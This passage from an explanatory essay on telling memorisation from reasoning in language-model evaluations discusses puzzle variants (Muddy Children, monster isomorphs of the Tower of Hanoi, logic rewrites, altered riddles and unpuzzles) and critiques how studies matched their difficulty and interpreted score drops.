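More recent work on related tasks suggests that models still have difficulty with partial information. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (July 2026) tested whether models could coordinate on the same choice by working out what another agent knows. They did best when both agents had the same information. When the information differed, they coordinated on the right choice only about 20–30% of the time, and they sometimes matched on a choice that the reasoning didn't support. Asking the models to reason explicitly tended to reduce these accidental matches, but it increased successful coordination only in the most capable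 models.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, describes a rerun of an older test on newer models. In that test, a model reads a conversation and answers questions about what the people in it know or believe. The rerun used 174 of the original 870 question sets, a language model graded the answers, and the human scores came from the original study, so the comparison is rough. Neither of these tasks has a counting rule that a model could have memorised, so they make it more plausible that tracking different people's knowledge is hard in itself, and that some of the drop on the grid is not caused by losing a familiar template.

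### The missing cell: easy puzzles with partial sight

A tester needs easy asymmetric puzzles to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of extra work. It would help to have some where the familiar rule still works and some where it fails.

For the first kind, *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups* (2022) offers a useful pattern, a variant in which the agents face a table of zeros and ones with certain columns hidden from each agent. They know that every row contains at least one 1, and they solve each row by counting rounds. The variant amounts to several copies of Muddy Children side by side.

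A simpler version would put ten children in two rooms of five. Each child sees the other four in the same room and nobody in the other room, and everyone knows this. The father announces to all of them that at least one child in each room is muddy. Each child can then ignore the other room and use the ordinary rule. If a model solves this version in words but fails when the same lines of sight appear as a matrix of ten rows, the matrix is causing the failure.

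Three children are enough for the second kind. Suppose only Bob is muddy, and he can see Anne but not Cath. Anne and Cath see everyone but themselves, everyone knows who sees whom, and the father says that at least one child is muddy. In round 1 nobody knows whether they are muddy, and in round 2 only Bob does. In round 3 the tester asks Anne whether she is muddy.

The correct answer is "No", but the familiar rule gives "Yes". Under that rule, a lone muddy child would have known in round 1, and Bob needed until round 2, so there must be two muddy children, and Anne can see that the other one isn't Cath. But Bob couldn't see Cath, so in round 1 she might have been the only muddy child, as far as he knew. When Cath didn't know in round 1, Bob could rule that out. Since he saw that Anne was clean, he knew that he was muddy himself. If Anne had been muddy, he would still have been unsure in round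 2.

This puzzle has seven worlds after the announcement, five after round 1 and two after round 2. A person can solve it by hand, and the prompt can describe who sees whom in a single sentence. A model that answers "Yes" here has probably applied the remembered rule, since there is no table of a hundred digits that could explain the error. If a model gets such puzzles right but fails with ten children and a random matrix, the amount of work is more likely to be the problem.

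A solver program can generate these puzzles. Three children who can't see themselves have six possible lines of sight, which gives 64 matrices, and 63 of them leave out at least one line. Each of those 63 can be paired with any of the seven combinations with at least one muddy child, giving 441 candidates. The program drops the candidates in which the questioned child never finds out, and marks those where the familiar rule gives the wrong answer. The tester can then compare a model's scores on marked and unmarked puzzles, matched for the number of rounds. All of the puzzles involve three children and partial sight, so a model that does much worse on the marked ones is probably using the rule.

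## Checking that the variants are equally hard

One retelling of Muddy Children could be harder than another even for a model that has never seen the puzzle, so a lower score on a higher rung may not mean that the model failed to recall a solution. Psychologists ran into this problem long before language models existed, when they gave people disguised versions of a single puzzle.

### Monsters and globes

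The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and, in a common version, three disks. A player moves one disk at a time, taking only the top disk from a peg and never putting a disk on a smaller one. In 1974 Hayes and Simon began publishing experiments with disguised versions, in which three monsters of different sizes hold three globes of different sizes. The puzzle ends when each monster has the globe that matches its size.

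Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules of two of these versions. In Monster Move, the monsters pass globes to one another. In Monster Change, each monster keeps its globe and changes the globe's size. Both match the original piece by piece:

| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Globe | Monster |
| Peg | Monster | Globe size |
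| Smallest disk | Largest globe | Largest monster |
| Only the top disk on a peg can move | Of two globes that one monster holds, only the larger can move | Of two globes of equal size, only the larger monster's can change |
| A disk can't go on a smaller disk | A globe can't go to a monster holding a larger globe | A globe can't change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

Monster Change and Monster Move each have 27 possible arrangements, connected by the same moves, but people took about twice as long to solve Monster Change. The 16-fold gap mentioned earlier comes from a wider range of versions that Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested in 1985, the easiest of which was the ordinary puzzle with disks and pegs.

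On a reduction ladder, that pattern would look like recall, because the famous version was the easiest. But familiarity can't easily explain the gap between the two monster puzzles, since neither was famous.

The researchers begin their explanation with what a solver has to hold in mind to check a move. In Monster Move, people were fairly quick to compare two globes held by the same monster, and slower when the globes were in different places. In Monster Change, they had to imagine the globe at its new size and then compare it with another. When the experimenters briefly showed people single moves and asked whether each was legal, people took longer to answer the more things they had to picture.

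These delays were too short to account for all of the difference in total time. The rest came from learning the rules. People began with a long phase of slow moves and frequent mistakes that brought them no closer to the goal. Then they moved quickly to the solution in the last minute or so, at about the same speed in every version. Nearly all the extra time on the harder puzzles went into the first phase.

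Suppose the small monster holds the large globe, the medium monster the small one, and the large monster the medium one. The small globe belongs with the small monster, but it can't go there while that monster holds a larger globe. So the solver has to plan two moves together, moving the large globe away and then passing the small one. By Kotovsky and Kushmerick's account, people can't plan this way while remembering and checking the rules fills their working memory, but they can after enough practice with the rules. The shortest solution is only five moves long.

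Kotovsky and Kushmerick built this account into a computer model with room for about five items in working memory. At first, the two rules for checking a move took up the space of three and four items in Monster Move, and four and five in Monster Change. Each time the model broke a rule, it had a 60% chance of compressing that rule into a single item in Monster Move, and a 30% chance in Monster Change. The model made about as many legal and illegal moves as people did, but Kotovsky and Kushmerick set both probabilities themselves, so they built in part of the difference in difficulty.

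A tester who only counted moves would have missed most of the difference between the two puzzles. People made an average of 15.5 legal moves in each puzzle across two starting positions. They made more illegal moves in Monster Change, 12 compared with 8.5 in the other puzzle, but that is well below a factor of two.

The solver's tools also affect how hard a puzzle is. *Thinking With a Mouse* describes an experiment in which people who moved the pieces on a screen solved a Monster Change puzzle in half the time of those who used paper and pencil. People who are timed on several rungs should therefore have the same tools on each. Likewise, a model should have the same limit on written reasoning on each rung.

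A language model can reread its prompt at any point, so a memory limit of five items doesn't apply to it directly. The part about learning rules may apply better, because QwQ-32B seemed to learn what misnamed Blocksworld actions meant as it reasoned, and it solved more puzzles when researchers gave it the results of that learning at the start.

### Rewriting premises with the laws of logic

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, tested how far wording alone can change a model's answers. They generated short logic problems made of facts, rules and a statement that the model had to judge true, false or uncertain. They then rewrote the rules using standard laws of logic and left the facts unchanged.

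In one example, Aurora studies cinema and doesn't collect videodisks. Anyone who watches classics or studies cinema can appreciate film history. If Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history, she contributes to film preservation. It follows that she contributes.

The researchers used three kinds of rewrite, where ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and → "if … then":

- Material implication replaces p → q with ¬p ∨ q. "If it rains, the match is off" becomes "Either it doesn't rain or the match is off."
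- Double negation replaces p with ¬¬p.
- De Morgan's laws replace ¬(p ∧ q) with ¬p ∨ ¬q, and ¬(p ∨ q) with ¬p ∧ ¬q.

Rewritten using De Morgan's laws, the rule about film history applies to people who "do not both fail to watch classics and fail to study cinema", the same people it covered before.

In a mixed version, the researchers chose a law at random for each step of the argument. They tested three models from 2025: o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B. Accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points from the original wording to the mixed version, and between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers changed. That is about 20 points more than would change if a model tried the same problem twice. Listing the laws in the prompt hardly helped. Gemini's score on the mixed version rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

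These problems were newly generated, so the models had no published answers to recall. A 20-point drop on a ladder therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost a remembered solution, even when the logic is provably the same.

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to models failing to recognise that the versions are equivalent. One of their two reasons for thinking that the rewrites weren't simply harder is that models' answers also changed between rewrites of comparable difficulty. Answers differed on 19.2% of problems between the mixed and material implication versions, and on 18.3% between the mixed and double negation versions. By comparison, Qwen's answers changed on only 2.6% of problems when it repeated a run.

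They also argue that if difficulty were the cause, right answers would turn wrong much more often than wrong answers turn right. But between the two rewrites, 12.5% of o3's answers changed from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right.

Both arguments compare one rewrite with another, whereas the drop that needs explaining is from the original wording to a rewrite. For any two versions,

drop in accuracy = share going from right to wrong − share going from wrong to right.

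The near balance in o3's answers shows only that its scores on the two rewrites were within 1.7 points of each other. Both rewrites could still be much harder than the original. For the model that lost 20 points, the share of answers that went from right to wrong must be 20 points larger than the share that went from wrong to right, and the two shares can total at most 37.5%. So at most 8.75% of its answers improved, and at least three got worse for every one that improved. Under Liu and colleagues' own test, a harder variant should produce this kind of imbalance.

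The disagreement between rewrites doesn't answer the question either, because the noise baseline comes from repeated runs on the original wording, which was easier for the models. A model whose answers are less certain on the rewrites will probably also change them more often between runs on the same rewrite. The right baseline would be two runs on each rewrite.

The rewrites take more work. In the original wording, a solver starts from the fact that Aurora studies cinema, infers that she watches classics or studies cinema, and concludes that she can appreciate film history. In the version rewritten with De Morgan's laws, the solver has to infer that it is false that she doesn't study cinema, and then that it is false that she does neither, before applying the rule. That makes three steps instead of two, or fifteen instead of ten over a chain of five such rules. A solver that gets each step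 right 97% of the time would finish the original chain correctly 74% of the time and the rewritten one 63% of the time. Its accuracy would therefore fall even if it had not relied on recall.

Some of the rewritten sentences are also ambiguous. One has the form "It is not the case that A or B, or C", where A and B are the two conditions in the rule about Aurora and C is that she contributes to film preservation. The intended meaning is that either "A or B" is false or she contributes. A reader could instead apply the "not" to everything after it and conclude that she doesn't contribute. Although the formulas are equivalent, a model could lose points for a reasonable misreading of the English.

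Liu and colleagues also built a remedy that fits the extra-work explanation. They converted each problem into a decision diagram, which branches on whether each basic fact is true, in a fixed order, and merges identical branches. Equivalent formulas over the same facts always give the same diagram. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems with if-then rules, once with an encoded form of the diagram and once without. Without it, in one training set-up, the model scored 71.0% on new problems with if-then rules and 59.0% on De Morgan rewrites. With it, the scores were 70.8% and 64.5%, so the gap roughly halved. The diagram does the unwrapping for the model, and the model then loses less. (It may equally have helped the model recognise equivalent forms, as the researchers believe.)

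A tester can use the same diagrams to check that a rewritten rule is still equivalent, but not that it's equally hard, because the diagrams leave out the wording.

### Science problems that only look matched

IsoSci, the set of paired science problems by Abdaljalil and colleagues, checks difficulty, among other things. The problems in each pair come from different sciences and share no formulas, constants or technical facts. Each problem is one of five types, such as substituting numbers into a formula or converting units, and takes three to five steps.

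Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote partners for existing science questions, which gave 429 candidate pairs. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each pair from 1 to 5 on whether the logic matched, the knowledge was separate, the difficulty was equal, and the problems were complete. A pair passed only if every score was at least 3.5. Of the 429 pairs, 217 passed, and the final set has 144.

Two experts with PhD-level training checked 50 candidate pairs, of which the models had accepted 25 and rejected 25. The experts agreed with each other on 42 pairs. The models had accepted 17 of those, and 16 of the 17 acceptances (94%) were right. The experts must have disagreed about the other eight accepted pairs, so both experts supported only 16 of the 25.

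The pair that the paper uses as its main example shows what a judge can overlook. The physics problem asks for the pressure of 2.0 moles of gas at 300 K in 49.2 litres:

P = nRT / V = (2.0 × 0.0821 × 300) / 49.2 ≈ 1.0 atm.

The chemistry problem asks for the pH of a weak acid with concentration C = 0.10 M and dissociation constant Kₐ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵:

pH = −log √(KₐC) = −log √(1.8 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ −log(0.00134) ≈ 2.87.

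Besides taking a square root and a logarithm, a careful solver of the chemistry problem would check that little of the acid dissociates. The pH formula is an approximation that works only in that case.

The marking makes the comparison even less fair, this time by favouring the chemistry problem. A numerical answer is accepted if it's within 2% of the correct value. For the gas problem, that allows a 2% error in the pressure. But pH is a logarithm, so 2% of 2.87 corresponds to an error of about 14% in the hydrogen ion concentration. A solver could misremember Kₐ by nearly 30% and still get the mark.

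Two other printed pairs have different faults. In one, water flows at 18 m/s through a pipe 2 cm across, and the solver has to find its speed where the pipe is 3 cm across. The pipe's cross-sectional area is proportional to the square of its width, so the answer is 18 × (2/3)² = 8 m/s. A solver who forgets to square gets 12 m/s, which is one of the options. The partner problem, about gas passing through a membrane, gives the areas directly, so the solver doesn't have to square anything.

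Both problems in the other pair are to find the probability that a sample average falls within a certain range. The answer key lists 0.6247 for both. That is correct for the first problem, but the range in the second runs from 2 standard errors below the mean to about 1.29 above it, so the right answer is about 0.88. A model that solved both problems correctly would get credit for only one. Three judges missed this error, which a short program would have caught. The two problems also use the same statistical theorem, though they're supposed to share no knowledge.

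These faults matter for the study's main finding. Abdaljalil and colleagues made five comparisons between a reasoning set-up and a standard one, and looked for problems that only the reasoning set-up solved. Counting each pair of problems once per comparison, they found such a gain in 69 cases, and in 63 of those only one of the two problems improved. They conclude that extra reasoning mostly helps models retrieve facts, because better reasoning should have improved both.

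A real improvement in reasoning would show up on both problems if they were equally hard and the standard set-up had failed both. If the standard set-up had already solved one, only the other could improve. If one problem is harder, better reasoning may be enough to solve only the easier one. The researchers acknowledge that a real improvement could show up on only one problem.

Many of the gains could also be chance. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had previously got wrong, but failed 20 it had got right. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained eight and lost nine. If Qwen's 21 gains had fallen at random among the 288 problems, both members would have improved in fewer than one pair on average. Both improved in two pairs. Scattered gains will almost always be one-sided, with only one member of a pair improving, whether or not they have anything to do with knowledge.

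### What to hold equal and what to measure

A tester can check most sources of difficulty before running a model. A program can measure everything in this table:

| What to compare | How to measure it | How the rungs can drift apart |
|---|---|---|
| Solution steps | Rounds up to the pivotal one, or operations in a calculation | Hiding Cath from Anne moves Anne's answer from round 2 to round 3 |
| Possible worlds | Worlds left at the start of each round | Two puzzles can both take three rounds but start with 7 and 56 worlds |
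| Size of numbers | Digits in each number | 12 × 34 takes four single-digit products, 1,234 × 567 takes twelve |
| Prompt length | Tokens, using each model's own tokeniser | An observation matrix for ten agents adds a hundred digits |
| Names | Tokens per name | A random string can take several tokens where "muddy" takes one or two |
| Negations | Uses of "not", "no", "never" and "fail to" | "Clean" becomes "not dax" |

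The last row describes a problem in the renamed Muddy Children prompt suggested earlier, about zorps that are "either dax or not dax". English has the word "clean" for a child without mud, but the invented vocabulary has no equivalent, so every clean child adds a negation. A solver has to think through sentences like "if I were not dax, then Bob would have seen no dax zorps". Adding a second invented word fixes this, as in "Each zorp is either dax or wug, and never both."

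No single measure of difficulty is enough. Counting rounds alone would not distinguish a puzzle with 7 worlds from one with 56. Counting worlds can mislead too, since a good solver may find a short argument that avoids listing them, as in the large asymmetric puzzle about child 0. It's best to record both counts and match the instances on as many measures as possible.

Volunteers who don't know the seed problem should then try the rungs. Each should see only one, because someone who has just solved the puzzle about children may recognise it in the version about gymnasts. The tester should record their times as well as their scores, since two versions can have the same success rate but very different solution times if everyone is patient enough to finish. For a model, the nearest equivalent to time is the length of its written reasoning.

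A human trial needs more people than one might expect. Suppose 50 people try each of two rungs, and 40 succeed on each. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 16 points, so one rung could still be much harder than the other. Even a large trial compares difficulty only for people. They may struggle with a long table of digits for different reasons than a model does, and the way a tokeniser splits a word doesn't affect them.

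When a rung needs something that the seed problem doesn't, the tester can add the same burden to the seed. For example, the symmetric version of Muddy Children doesn't need the random observation matrix used on the asymmetric rung, but the prompt can include a matrix anyway, with zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else. The familiar rule still works, so any drop from the score on the ordinary wording shows how much having to read a table lowers the score. A model could notice the pattern and ignore the rest of the digits, so this probably underestimates the effect on the asymmetric rung. The tester can check negations the same way, by replacing "clean" with "not muddy" throughout the original puzzle and measuring how far the score drops.

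## The opposite test: keeping the wording and changing the answer

A model can do worse on a retold puzzle for reasons unrelated to recall, such as unfamiliar vocabulary or extra steps. A tester can get more direct evidence by keeping the familiar wording and changing a detail so that the remembered answer is wrong. If the model still gives the old answer, it probably didn't get it from the facts in the prompt.

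Adding one sentence to Muddy Children can change its answer. In the standard version, where Anne and Bob are the muddy children, Anne doesn't know she is muddy until round 2. If the added sentence puts the children in front of a mirror, each can see their own face, so Anne knows in round 1. A model that still answers "round 2" has probably recited the standard solution. This altered-answer variant is easier than the original, so added difficulty can't explain the mistake.

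### Four versions of one puzzle

A tester can also retell the mirror puzzle with gymnasts by giving each gymnast a sheet that includes their own result. That makes four versions, which combine familiar or new wording with original or changed logic. The table shows how three kinds of solver would do when asked in which round Anne first knows.

| Version | Correct answer | Only recalls | Recalls if the text is familiar, otherwise reasons | Always reasons |
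|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, no mirror | Round 2 | Right | Right | Right |
| Children with a mirror | Round 1 | Says "round 2" | Says "round 2" | Right |
| Gymnasts, own result missing | Round 2 | Guesses | Right | Right |
| Gymnasts, own result included | Round 1 | Guesses | Right | Right |

A ladder that only retells the puzzle leaves out the versions with changed logic. On the other two versions, a solver that reasons only when it can't recall a solution gets everything right, so it scores the same as a solver that always reasons. Only the version with the children and the mirror distinguishes the two solvers.

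A solver that relies on reduction could also answer "round 2" for the gymnasts who can read their own results, by translating the story back into Muddy Children and missing the detail that makes the old solution wrong.

Changing the logic may make a puzzle easier or harder whatever the wording, and a tester can subtract that effect. Let a and b be the accuracy on the original and altered puzzles in the familiar wording, and c and d the same in the new wording. The extra loss that comes with the familiar wording is

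(a − b) − (c − d).

Suppose a model scores 95% on the original problems and 50% on the altered ones in the familiar wording, and 85% and 90% in the new wording. The alteration lowers its score by 45 points in the familiar wording and raises it by 5 in the new one, so the extra loss is 50 points. The tester should also count how often the model gives the old answer to the altered problems. Some of those answers will be ordinary mistakes, so the tester needs a baseline, which is how often the model makes the same mistake on the altered problems in the new wording.

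In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied these opposite predictions to school maths problems that three open-weight models could answer without writing out their reasoning. They changed one number in each problem, after which a model relying on recall should still give the old answer. Separately, they paraphrased each problem, which should disrupt recall more than calculation. With ten attempts per problem, the largest model gave the old answer to 32% of the changed problems in English and solved 81% of the paraphrased ones. (With written reasoning, the figures were 20% and 99%.) About 10% of the edits had left the correct answer unchanged, so some of those old answers were right. The model seems to have recalled some answers but calculated most.

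A model may also give the old answer because it knows the subject rather than because it remembers the puzzle, much as GPT-4o could translate into Welsh without the examples. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) raises this doubt about altered UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, where models gave answers that the changed text couldn't support.

When a question has only a few possible answers, an unlucky guess can look like recall. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door with a goat behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, changed the answer from switching to staying. In their version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a golden sheep, and the contestant wants the golden sheep. The host,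 who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

Imagine six games. In two, the contestant has picked the golden sheep, so the host has to reveal the ordinary one. In two, the contestant has picked the car, and the host reveals the ordinary sheep in one of them. In the last two, the contestant has picked the ordinary sheep, so the host can only reveal the golden one. The host therefore reveals the ordinary sheep in three games, and in two of those the contestant already has the golden sheep and should stay.

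Several models answered "switch", which is consistent with recalling the famous answer. But the question offered only "switch", "not switch" and "equivalent", so a model picking at random between the two wrong answers would also choose "switch" half the time. An altered-answer variant is more informative when the old answer is a number or a name that few solvers would reach by accident.

### Puzzles made trivial

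In July 2025, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* introduced 97 "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles that small edits had made trivial. In one of the originals, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third toggles every third one, and so on. Ten lockers are open at the end. The unpuzzle stops after the second person, so 50 lockers are open, but a Gemini model answered "10" to both versions.

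All ten models in the study did worse on the trivial versions. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest drop, from 87.6% to 74.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest, from 79.4% to 17.5%.

The researchers then retold 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings. One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle asks whether they can all end up the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the numbers of the other two must both reach zero, so the difference between those numbers must start as a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

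The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. The retelling has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third team. The solution is the same, since the Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off.

These are the scores on the 64 puzzles:

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Retold unpuzzle |
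|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |

Every model did better on the retold unpuzzles. A model that can pair off football fans but not chameleons has the skill the unpuzzle requires. The two versions have the same logic, so the model probably fails on the chameleon version because its text resembles the famous puzzle.

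But the retelling removed only some of the failures. GPT-4o gained 19 points and still got nearly half of the retold unpuzzles wrong. Some of those remaining failures may also come from recall, since a model could recognise the chameleon puzzle even when it is retold with football fans. The evidence of recall is weak for o3, which did slightly better on the unpuzzles than on the originals and gained about three puzzles from the retelling.

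The way the researchers chose the puzzles also widened the gap. They told the people writing the unpuzzles to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to try again if the models didn't. The filter described earlier rejected any retelling that the rewriting model got wrong. These steps favour low scores on the unpuzzles and high scores on the retellings, even for models not used in the selection, because questions that are easy for one model tend to be easy for others. A tester should write both versions before seeing any model's answers.

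The study also has no retold versions of the original puzzles, so it's hard to rule out that the new settings were simply clearer. If retelling the originals also raised scores, clearer wording would explain some of the gain.

The models' written solutions are stronger evidence of recall than the scores. Four people read the solutions and marked any that wrongly brought in material from the original puzzle. They marked 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with almost the entire old solution in 31 cases, and o1 did so in 22.

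One example uses a famous question about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? As in the Taylor Swift problem, the option with fewer conditions is more probable. The unpuzzle adds that Linda *is* active in the feminist movement, and changes the options to her being a bank teller or her being active in the movement. The second is certain. But o1 chose the first and explained that a combination of two facts can't be more probable than one of them, though neither option was a combination any more.

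Reusing parts of the original solution sometimes led to a correct answer. On the altered chameleon problem, o1 went through the original argument about multiples of 3, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon ending, and concluded that such an ending was possible. It never mentioned the obvious pairing. Because such answers are scored as correct, accuracy on altered questions can understate how much a model relies on the original.

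### Riddles without the trick

The unpuzzle study tested models that newer ones have since replaced. In June 2026, Fascendini and colleagues ran a similar test on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

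Each model answered every question ten times. On average, the models were right 84.9% of the time on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. One hundred people, each given six questions, scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The altered riddles were easier for people, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' lower scores on them.

The human scores don't show how well people resist an answer they already know. Fascendini and colleagues excluded responses from participants who had come across a riddle before, so the remaining responses came from people with no remembered answer to resist. A fairer comparison would teach people the original riddles first and give them the altered ones later.

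The researchers used their completion test to find out which riddles the models had memorised, giving them the first 40% of each real riddle. They counted a completion as nearly verbatim if it scored at least 0.8 on a measure of word overlap, where 1 is an exact copy.

| Model | Completed nearly verbatim | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
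| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Models that completed more riddles also tended to answer more of the real ones correctly. That alone is weak evidence of recall, because a more capable model may both remember more text and solve more riddles.

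Comparing individual riddles gives stronger evidence. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to answer that riddle correctly and the less likely it was to get the altered version right. An increase of one standard deviation in overlap multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the real riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. For a model that otherwise had an even chance on both, this would mean about a 59% chance on the real riddle and a 43% chance on the altered one. General ability should raise both chances, whereas remembering the original answer helps with the real riddle and makes an error on the altered one more likely.

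Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but its score fell by only 10 points, compared with 63 for Opus. Memorising a riddle evidently doesn't prevent a model from detecting that the question has changed.

The paper reports that extended reasoning was off for all nine models, but it describes turning the setting off only for Qwen3.5 and leaving the others at their defaults. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned by default, that could explain some of its advantage. The prompt also asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which leaves little room for working through the problem or revising the answer. The results are therefore better evidence of how the models answer quickly than of what they can work out.

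Some of the altered riddles have more than one defensible answer. For example, the cowboy who leaves on Monday could still have a horse called Sunday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per question, but their main figures also count sensible alternatives as correct. Under the stricter marking, people scored 36.7% on the real riddles and 77.4% on the altered ones, and the models still did much worse on the altered ones.

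On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors involved looking for a trick that wasn't there. But a far-fetched answer isn't always the published one. A model may have learned that questions in this style usually have a trick, without remembering the particular riddle. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick could be reasonable, given how riddles usually work, but point out that the model still hasn't checked whether the question needs one. This general habit wouldn't easily explain why models did worse on the altered versions of the riddles they knew best.

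A model might also treat "Monday" as a typing error and answer the original riddle. Testers can reduce this problem by adding a sentence such as "The question is worded exactly as intended." They should also record whether a wrong answer matches the published answer or uses some other trick.

### A score for memorisation

Researchers were already using altered-answer variants in 2024, when *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* based a score on them. The paper used puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. For example, Oliver says, "I am a knight and Jacob is a knave," and Jacob says, "Oliver and I are the same kind."

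If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is a knight too. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so Oliver is the other kind, a knight. Oliver is a knight either way, so what he says about Jacob is true, and Jacob is a knave. Suppose Jacob instead says, "At least one of us is a knave." If this were false, both would be knights, but a knight can't say something false. So the statement is true, Jacob is a knight, and Oliver is the knave. Similar reasoning solves both puzzles, but the remembered answer is now wrong about both people.

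The memorisation score combines a model's accuracy on the original puzzles with its consistency, which is the share of the puzzles it solved that it still solves after a small change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency).

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 36 of those after the change, its consistency is 36/90 = 0.4 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54, the share of all 100 puzzles that it lost. Accuracy has to be part of the formula because a model can only lose puzzles it solved at first. One that solves almost none will score low, but that doesn't mean it reasons well.

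The score counts every lost puzzle as a sign of memorisation, whether or not the model gave the old answer. A solver that has memorised nothing can therefore score above zero. If it has a 50% chance of solving each puzzle, it will on average solve half of the originals and lose half of those after the change, for a score of 0.25. That is the highest score it can expect if the changed puzzles are no harder.

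The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on example puzzles. On the eight-person puzzles from this training, the memorisation score reached about 0.5, twice what unreliable reasoning alone would produce. Scores were generally lower on puzzles the models had not trained on, which also suggests memorisation.

But the models had learned more than the answers, because training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved their accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. In the largest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. The same training can therefore produce both a high memorisation score and an ability to reason.

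### Microsoft's ladder of reasoning

RE-IMAGINE, by Xu and colleagues at Microsoft, also includes altered-answer variants in its ladder, though not under that name. A program turns each problem into computer code, changes the code and runs it to get the new answer. For most kinds of change, a language model then turns the changed code back into words. In *A Ladder of Reasoning*, Lawrence says the aim is to make problems that are no harder for a solver using the right method, but impossible for one that only reproduces the original answers.

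One of the maths problems is about a woman who sells eggs. Suppose she has 16 eggs, eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. She earns $18. The following examples show the kinds of change at each level:

| Level | Change | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | None | The original problem | $18 |
| 2. Mutate | New numbers | 20 eggs, six eaten, five baked, $3 each | $27 |
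| 2. Mutate | Irrelevant information | "Her neighbour eats twice as many eggs." | $18 |
| 3. Imagine | A different value, added at the end | "Suppose she bakes with six eggs instead." | $14 |
| 3. Imagine | An extra dependence | "Suppose she gives one egg away before selling the rest." | $16 |
| 3. Imagine | A condition | "Suppose she bakes nothing if she eats more than two eggs." | $26 |

Most models scored about 95% on the original school maths problems. Nearly all of them lost around 10 points when only the numbers changed, and more at the third level. Faulty questions can't explain the 10 points, since a manual check found problems with only 3.3% of the renumbered questions. Recall is one possible cause, but awkward numbers could also lead to more arithmetic mistakes. Counting how many of the wrong answers were "$18" would help to distinguish the two causes.

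The third level adds a step to every problem, so Xu and colleagues checked whether longer solutions explained the lower scores. They didn't seem to, because models did worse on third-level problems with three steps than on originals with seven. But counting arithmetic steps leaves out the work of going back and revising an earlier statement. The study's programming questions show that this work matters. The researchers made the same kinds of changes either directly in the code or in a note after it, and models did worst when the change was in a note and they had to apply it themselves.

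Some of the errors may also have come from unfamiliarity with this kind of problem. The main experiment gave each model eight worked examples, all from the original problems. When the researchers also included worked examples of changed problems, most models did significantly better on the changed problems.

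## Running the variants and testing whether a drop is real

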